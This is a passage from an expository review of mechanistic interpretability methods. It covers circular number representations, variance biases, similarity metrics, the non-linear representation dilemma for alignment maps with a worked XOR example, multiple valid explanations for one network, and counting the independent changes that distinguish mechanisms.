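The training text also mattered. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in it with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer's spikes remained but its probes' accuracy fell to chance. So a model needs more than number frequencies to represent digits in a form that probes can read. It can learn to do this from the words and other numbers around each number, without special training on addition.

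Training on addition alone could also produce circles. Circular representations emerged when the network had to give the answer in several tokens of up to three digits, so that each token required a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer was a single token, the representation varied with the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. A circle is therefore better evidence about the method when few other methods would solve the task.

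Fu and colleagues warn against inferring modular structure from spikes alone, and cite Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition as an example. The warning is sound, but there is also a different kind of evidence, since removing the sine and cosine directions from such a network destroys its accuracy. Feucht and colleagues' account of addition in Llama-3.1-8B also relies on more than spikes, because they moved sums between tasks. The decimal periods of Llama's circles are weak evidence on their own, because we would expect almost any language model to learn them from ordinary text.

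### Easy features take up more of the variance

One feature may explain much more of the variance in a network's representations than another, even when both matter equally for its output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two binary features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network reports both from its last hidden layer in the same way, but the easy feature explains over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%.

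If each feature lies along one direction and its two values are equally common, a tenfold difference in variance means that the values of the easy feature are about 3.2 times as far apart as those of the hard feature. A readout can compensate by using a weight 3.2 times as large for the hard feature, so the two features can be equally clear in the output even though the easy one dominates plots of the activations. If the network had weighted its features by their contribution to the output, as in the minimum-norm theory, we would expect them to have similar shares of the variance. The large difference suggests that trained networks can be far from this weighting.

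Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that, besides difficulty, the order in which a network learns features and their position in the input affect how much variance they take up. Some of these biases depend on the architecture and the optimiser in complicated ways. They can also change which features a network relies on when it learns a later task, so they may eventually affect the algorithm.

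Principal component analysis shows features that are easy to compute first and may miss harder ones. The intermediate results of an algorithm are often hard to compute. The parity of a sum, for example, is harder to compute than a single input bit. The main principal components also did not show Mistral 7B's circle of answers to weekday questions.

Comparisons between networks have the same problem. *Representation biases* reports that similarity analysis rates a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature as very similar to one trained only on the easy feature. Two networks may therefore score as highly similar because they share easy features, even if the computations a researcher wants to compare differ.

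Searching for low-variance directions is not enough by itself. In the Mess3 network, ordinary regression found a low-variance plane that had hardly any effect on the output.

### Can better measures separate mechanisms?

Some researchers argue that the usual measures of similarity are too crude, and that a better one would distinguish networks that work differently. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, propose comparing how two networks stretch the space of inputs. Let J be the matrix that describes how the activation changes when the input changes slightly. A small step v in the input then moves the activation by a squared distance of

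vᵀJᵀJv.

For each input, one finds the directions in which the first network stretches the space most and least compared with the second. If λ_max and λ_min are the ratios of squared distances in those directions, the difference between the networks at that input is

1 − √(λ_min / λ_max).

The full measure, metric similarity analysis, averages this difference over the inputs. The difference is 0 if one network doubles all the distances of the other, and ½ if it doubles them in one direction and leaves them unchanged in another.

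One test of the new measure used networks that sort the points of a square into classes. Networks with small starting weights learn new features (rich learning), while networks with large starting weights stay close to their random starting point (lazy learning). A standard method that rotates one set of activations onto the other rated a rich and a lazy network as nearly identical. The new measure rated them as much less similar than two networks of the same kind with different random seeds. The rich network had pulled points towards the centre of each class and stretched the space near the boundaries between classes.

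The labels "rich" and "lazy" are independent of the measure because Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino set the starting weights. But these labels describe how a network learned, and nobody reverse-engineered the networks to find out which intermediate variables they compute. In another test, two types of recurrent network had to remember a pair of angles. The measure grouped the networks by architecture and by whether they had been trained, which are also known labels but not algorithms.

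The changes in the XOR table also affect this measure. Rotations and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged, but JᵀJ is a sum with one term per neuron, so an unused neuron that only some networks have alters it without changing the output. The measure also requires inputs that vary continuously, which makes it difficult to apply to separate tokens such as weekdays.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) came closer to known algorithms by studying modular addition, the combination of permutations, and the parity of three hidden bits. They grouped the activations in the last hidden layer by the correct answer. Centre alignment measures how similar the directions of two groups' centres are, and axis alignment does the same for the directions in which the groups spread out. As MLPs learned, centre alignment rose and axis alignment fell. The opposite happened in transformers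 on every task where they compared the two architectures. Chou and colleagues conclude that these measures can distinguish different algorithms for the same task.

The evidence supports a consistent difference between the architectures, but it doesn't yet support that conclusion. Earlier researchers had worked out algorithms for these tasks in other networks, and the main analysis doesn't check which of them the new networks use. This check would be particularly important for modular addition, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same flat disc in the first layer of transformers and of MLPs that add their embeddings. It is also unclear how to interpret axis alignment. Chou and colleagues first state that higher axis alignment makes the answers easier to separate, but then state that the fall in axis alignment in MLPs makes them easier to separate.

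The XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues are far simpler, but their formulas show exactly which variable each one computes. One type of sum network is the mirror image of the formula used above,

ReLU(2 − s) − 2 · ReLU(1 − s).

The mirror-image network also computes XOR from the sum, and it gives the same outputs as the original for a and b between 0 and 1. But the correlation between their HᵀH matrices is −0.66, compared with −0.03 between the original and the difference network, so by this score the original is more similar to a network that computes a different variable.

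We can sort the six types correctly by checking which inputs collide, meaning that they have the same activation. In all three types of sum network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) collide while (0, 0) and (1, 1) do not, and in the difference networks it is the other way round. The extra neuron in the table gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) different activations, but they collide again when we leave out the neurons whose readout weight is zero.

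## Can any algorithm be matched to any network if the map is free enough?

Collisions, where different inputs produce the same activation, classify the XOR networks correctly, but exact collisions almost never occur in real transformers. Researchers therefore rely on interchange interventions, which need an alignment map from activations to the variables of the claimed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task can be matched to every network that solves it.

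Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a rotation as its map, but Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible function φ. They apply φ to an original activation h_o and a source activation h_c. They then copy the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable from φ(h_c) into φ(h_o), and apply φ⁻¹ to the result to get the patched activation.

The theorem has five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as one can list all finite strings of tokens.
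- Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes the rest of the network give that answer without a tie.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own coordinate, in layers that respect the order of the computation, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

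The proof also uses the fact that networks are continuous. It covers only patches whose values come from real inputs or from earlier patches of this kind. Sutter and colleagues prove that the assumption of distinct activations holds for transformers with random initial weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem suggests that it still holds after training. The assumption about answers fails for the few translation models in which some tokens can never rank first.

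### Four inputs and sixteen codes

As a small example of the construction, suppose a network computes the XOR of two bits, a and b. Its hidden layer has two neurons, one that already holds the XOR and one that holds a. The network outputs 1 if the XOR neuron is above 0.5, and ignores the other neuron.

| Input (a, b) | Activation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
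| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 4) |

The network has already finished the task by this layer, so the claim that the layer holds b and a later step combines it with a is false. If the claim were true, patching b from a source input into an original input would give the XOR of the original a and the source b.

No linear patch can do this. If the original input is (0, 0), patches from (0, 1) and (1, 1) should both change the answer to 1, so each has to raise the XOR neuron by more than 0.5. The activation for (1, 0) is the sum of the activations for these two inputs, so a linear patch from (1, 0) raises the neuron by more than 1. But b is 0 in (1, 0), so the answer should stay 0.

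An unrestricted map can use the codes in the last column, where each number identifies the whole input. The first number is the coordinate for b, and the second is the spare coordinate. Patching the first number from (1, 1) into (0, 0) produces the code (4, 1), which belongs to no real input. The 4 means that the source had b = 1, and the 1 means that the original had a = 0, so the algorithm predicts the answer 1. We can choose where φ⁻¹ sends this code, so we send it to an unused activation where the XOR neuron is above 0.5, such as (0.9, 0.3).

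Twelve of the sixteen possible codes are mixed in this way. Six need an activation that leads to the answer 1, and six need one that leads to 0. Once each mixed code has its own activation, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. To support the claim that the layer holds a instead of b, we would keep the four original codes and map the mixed ones to different activations.

The proof does the same for infinitely many inputs. Each coordinate of the code identifies the input by itself, which is possible because the inputs are countable and a coordinate can take any real value. The mixed codes are also countable, but a continuous region of activations produces each answer, so there are always enough unused activations. The proof repeats the construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to preserve the information about earlier variables and patches.

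In this construction the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to provide some activation for each answer, so it hardly needs to solve the task. If the network got all four XOR questions wrong, the four patches that combine an input with itself would fail, because φ⁻¹(φ(h)) is just h and the network would repeat its wrong answer. The other twelve patches would still succeed. With 1,000 inputs, only 1,000 of the million ordered pairs would combine an input with itself.

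### Maps that networks can learn

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible networks (RevNets), whose inputs can be computed exactly from their outputs. They first returned to the hierarchical equality task, (w = x) = (y = z), with a three-layer network of 16 neurons per layer.

With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell sharply in the last layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was close to 100% in every layer, which removed the difference between layers that had seemed to show where the network computes and uses the equalities. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA in networks with random weights. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high IIA too.

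They also ran the Mary and John task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, again using the variable for whether the giver's name came first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a RevNet reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size. The trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models scored lower than their untrained versions.

In the largest model, an eight-layer RevNet scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. RevNets with one or two layers reached 100% later in training. Linear maps came close to 100% only at the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. The drop in how complex a map must be to score well is better evidence about learning than any single score, because it shows that training makes the variable easier to extract.

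Even RevNets failed to match one algorithm to the network. In the equality task, accuracy stayed at about 50%, which is chance, for the algorithm that stores only the identity of w until the final step. A perfect map exists according to the theorem, and the researchers found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs, but training had pushed many activations very close together. In the last layer, the smallest distance between inputs with the same two equality values was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose equality values differed. A map that recovers w has to separate these close neighbours. A RevNet did so with over 99% accuracy on the 1,000 examples it was trained on, but stayed at or below 55% when it had to fit 1.28 million. In this case the geometry was evidence against an algorithm, because the map had limited capacity.

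### Why the maps worked on new data

The construction in the proof memorises, since it chooses a destination for each mixed code separately. The learned maps did more than memorise, because most of these scores come from held-out data. Sutter and colleagues leave the full explanation open, but one experiment suggests that overlap between the training and test data contributed. The test sentences about two people were new, but the names in them also appeared in the training data. With entirely new names, even complex maps failed in the untrained Pythia-410M. In the trained model, a RevNet still scored 100% and a linear map did reasonably well.

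An untrained transformer probably preserves information about which names appeared where, but in a scrambled form that a flexible map can learn to decode only for the names it was trained on. A trained model is more likely to represent "the first name is repeated" in a similar way for all names, so a map learned on some names also works on others. Testing the map on new names therefore revealed a false match that testing it on new sentences had not.

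Held-out data did not have the same effect in the equality task. The objects were random vectors from a continuous range, so test objects would almost never repeat training objects. Maps for untrained networks still scored over 80%. Equality is simple enough that a flexible map can learn to compute it for any objects if the layer passes on enough information about them. A test on new inputs is useful only if the map cannot solve them without something the network has learned.

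Another check is to compare IIA with the network's own accuracy. If patched runs give the right answers to questions that the network normally gets wrong, the map may be supplying the computation. But the network may also compute the variable correctly and fail at a later step, as Llama-3.1-8B does when it adds months correctly but names the wrong month.

### Which limit on the map is justified?

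An unrestricted map can turn a circle of weekdays into a line or an unordered cloud, so the only geometric property it must preserve is whether two activations are distinct. Any stronger conclusion about an algorithm requires a limit on the map. Sutter and colleagues call the difficulty of choosing this limit the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers can miss a variable that the network uses if the limit is strict, or find variables that it doesn't use if the limit is loose.

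Requiring low dimension does not by itself limit which algorithms can be matched to a network, because the proof uses only one coordinate for each variable. It does become a limit if the map must also be linear, since a linear map cannot pack several independent numbers into one coordinate and recover them all.

Requiring the map to be smooth isn't enough either when there are finitely many inputs. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can move any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size. The jumps in the XOR example could be replaced with a smooth map that bends very sharply. The useful restriction limits how much the map can stretch small distances, or the size of the network that computes it. The failure to recover w shows that such a restriction can make a difference, but not where to set it. Researchers who train probes have faced the same question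 for years. They have proposed controls for memorisation and penalties for complex probes, but have not agreed on a standard.

The assumption that networks represent variables linearly has more support. Later parts of a network begin by multiplying activations by matrices, so they can easily use linearly available information. Studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax have also used linear maps to locate variables. When Geiger and colleagues discussed the theorem in their paper on computational explanation, they knew of no variable in a pretrained language model with both a nonlinear representation and a demonstrated causal role. The circular representations of weekdays don't contradict this, because they lie in two-dimensional linear subspaces. However, most of these studies looked only for linear representations, so their success can't show how many variables they missed.

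Sutter and colleagues tested this directly in networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to report whether c = d is true along with at least one of a = b and e = f. One algorithm first computes "a = b and c = d" and "c = d and e = f", then checks whether either is true. The other first computes "c = d" and "a = b or e = f", then checks whether both are true. The researchers trained each network to hold one algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of the second layer. With linear maps, that algorithm had an IIA of about 100%, while the other had 75% or 65%, depending on which algorithm the network was trained to use. With RevNets as the maps, both algorithms had an IIA of almost 100%.

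In this experiment, the researchers could identify the right algorithm with a linear map but not with a flexible one. But they had placed the variables in separate neurons, where a linear map is sure to find them, so the result doesn't show that networks trained only on correct answers store their variables that way. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, so they too may supply part of the computation.

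### Can prediction supply the limit?

The theorem revives an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that implementing a computation is trivial if physical states can be paired freely with computational states. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the causal relations the computation specifies. Interchange interventions test these relations, but the theorem shows that a free map can satisfy even this requirement.

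Geiger and colleagues accept the result. In their view, a network with a perfect map does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use the map to control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. They compare the theorem to proofs that any agent succeeding at certain tasks must contain a model of its environment. But they argue that a true claim about implementation can still be a poor explanation.

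Their example is a circuit for the equality task that computes two results from its inputs: whether the first pair matches, and the final answer. It never separately computes whether the second pair matches. A suitable map can still recover this variable by comparing the two results. But the theory requires changing the variable on its own, which takes complicated changes to the circuit's functions. Few people would say that this circuit works by checking each pair separately.

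Geiger and colleagues attribute this intuition to what we want from explanations. Researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to predict what it will do on new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should succeed with arrows too, as long as they can tell up from down. A map fitted to shapes and faces supports this prediction only if it uses states that the child would also use for arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models behave on variants of a task, such as the same price question in a different currency.

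Prediction is a better reason to limit the map than a general preference for linear maps, because we can test how well a map predicts new cases. The untrained Pythia model's map failed on new names and was correctly ruled out. Prediction doesn't give one rule for all networks, and Geiger and colleagues expect suitable limits to differ between systems and tasks. They cite the 2026 studies of curved representations by Karkada and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues as a reason to expect that linear maps won't always be enough.

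These studies suggest a compromise in which the measured shape determines the map. For weekdays, a researcher could restrict the map to a plane and an angle in it. The angle is a nonlinear function of the activation, but the map has few adjustable parts, and the researcher can fix them before seeing any patching results. The map is therefore much less able to fit an arbitrary algorithm than a RevNet is.

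### Several explanations can pass together

Limiting the map still doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined networks that compute simple logical functions and were small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. It found four kinds of ambiguity: different circuits (subsets of the network's parts) reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several possible interpretations, several algorithms matched the same network under interventions, and the same algorithm matched different subspaces.

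The two-neuron XOR network from earlier sections, ReLU(s) − 2 · ReLU(s − 1) with s = a + b, shows how several algorithms can match at once. If we read outputs above 0.5 as 1, at least three algorithms have an IIA of 100%:

| Variables | Place | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| "a or b" and "a and b" | One neuron each | Answer 1 if only "a or b" is true |
| The sum of a and b | Both neurons together | Answer 1 if the sum is 1 |
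| The XOR of a and b | Both neurons together | Copy the XOR |

The claims about the sum and the XOR pass easily, because patching both neurons replaces the entire hidden layer. The claim about "or" and "and" also predicts what happens when we patch either neuron alone. For example, taking the ReLU(s) neuron from (0, 0) and the ReLU(s − 1) neuron from (1, 1) gives an output of −2, which counts as 0, as this algorithm predicts. This claim passes more tests than the other two but doesn't contradict them, because they describe the same network in less detail.

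### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

If several descriptions fit a network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks share a description. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They also use the similarity of representations to state conditions that are necessary and sufficient for this equivalence within their theory.

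Their method doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm. It creates variants of two networks by altering parts of each that don't contribute to the behaviour. It then checks whether each network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness depends on how well a linear map can turn one set of representations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

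Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same program had high scores. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The score can therefore also indicate how closely two algorithms are related.

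They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming the recipient, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their representations less similar even if both families used the same algorithm.

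Comparing each network with its own variants partly answers Theiss and colleagues' warning that unused neurons can change a network's geometry, because the variants show how much such changes matter. But the researcher has to know which parts of the network are irrelevant, and variants made from one network may cover only a small fraction of the networks that run its algorithm. The method also still restricts the map, because its measure of closeness allows only linear maps.

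### Counting the changes a mechanism allows

In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) distinguishes mechanisms by how their predictions can change. Suppose two networks answer all 49 weekday questions with the same probabilities, but one stores a separate answer for each question and the other uses one rule for all 49. Changing a stored answer can leave the other 48 unchanged, while changing the rule affects every answer.

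To count the independent changes, let p be the number of possible answers. Each of the p² questions has p scores, one per answer. Adding the same amount to all the scores for one question doesn't change the probabilities, so each question has p − 1 independent changes and a table has p²(p − 1). Under the shared rule, the score of answer c depends only on c − a − b modulo p, so the rule has p scores and, for the same reason, p − 1 independent changes. For p = 7, the table has 294 independent changes and the rule has 6.

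The same calculation works for other rules that treat groups of cases alike. The count is the number of groups of question–answer pairs whose scores must change together, minus the number of groups of questions. For the table this is 343 − 49 = 294, and for the shared rule it is 7 − 1 = 6. Duplicating weights or adding unused ones doesn't change the count, but it can change the geometry of the activations. Because the count describes changes in predictions and not the shape of the activations, the weekdays could form a circle in either case.

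The number of independent changes depends on which changes the researcher chooses to allow. Lžičař trained ordinary networks on modular addition and found 294 independent changes for p = 7 when all the weights could vary. Keeping only the part of those changes that fits the shared rule reduced the count to 6. Networks with random weights gave the same two numbers, so the counts don't show that training had produced a shared rule.

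In a second experiment, Lžičař tested whether specified changes can identify a known mechanism. The experiment used Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights, on two programs that detect the letter *a* followed by *b*. One program checks the pair jointly, and the other checks each letter separately. Both programs gave the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters.

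At four intermediate steps, the compiler showed which two directions in the residual stream held the relevant information. Lžičař removed these directions and measured how the output scores changed. Lžičař then tested how well small, independent changes in the strengths of each candidate pair of directions predicted this effect on held-out sequences. The compiler's pair had an error of practically zero. Other pairs of named directions had errors of at least 0.67, and the best of 500 random pairs had errors between 0.009 and 0.058, depending on the step. The test favoured the compiler's pair because the effect to be predicted came from removing that pair. The result shows that the measure can recognise a correct candidate, but not that it can find one in an ordinary trained network.

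The negative controls show that the method cannot always distinguish the compiler's pair of directions from a random pair. At the last step of each program, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's. When Lžičař also allowed the two directions in each pair to mix freely, nearly all the random pairs matched the compiler's at three of the four intermediate steps. As with alignment maps, allowing more kinds of change made it harder to tell the right mechanism from a wrong one.
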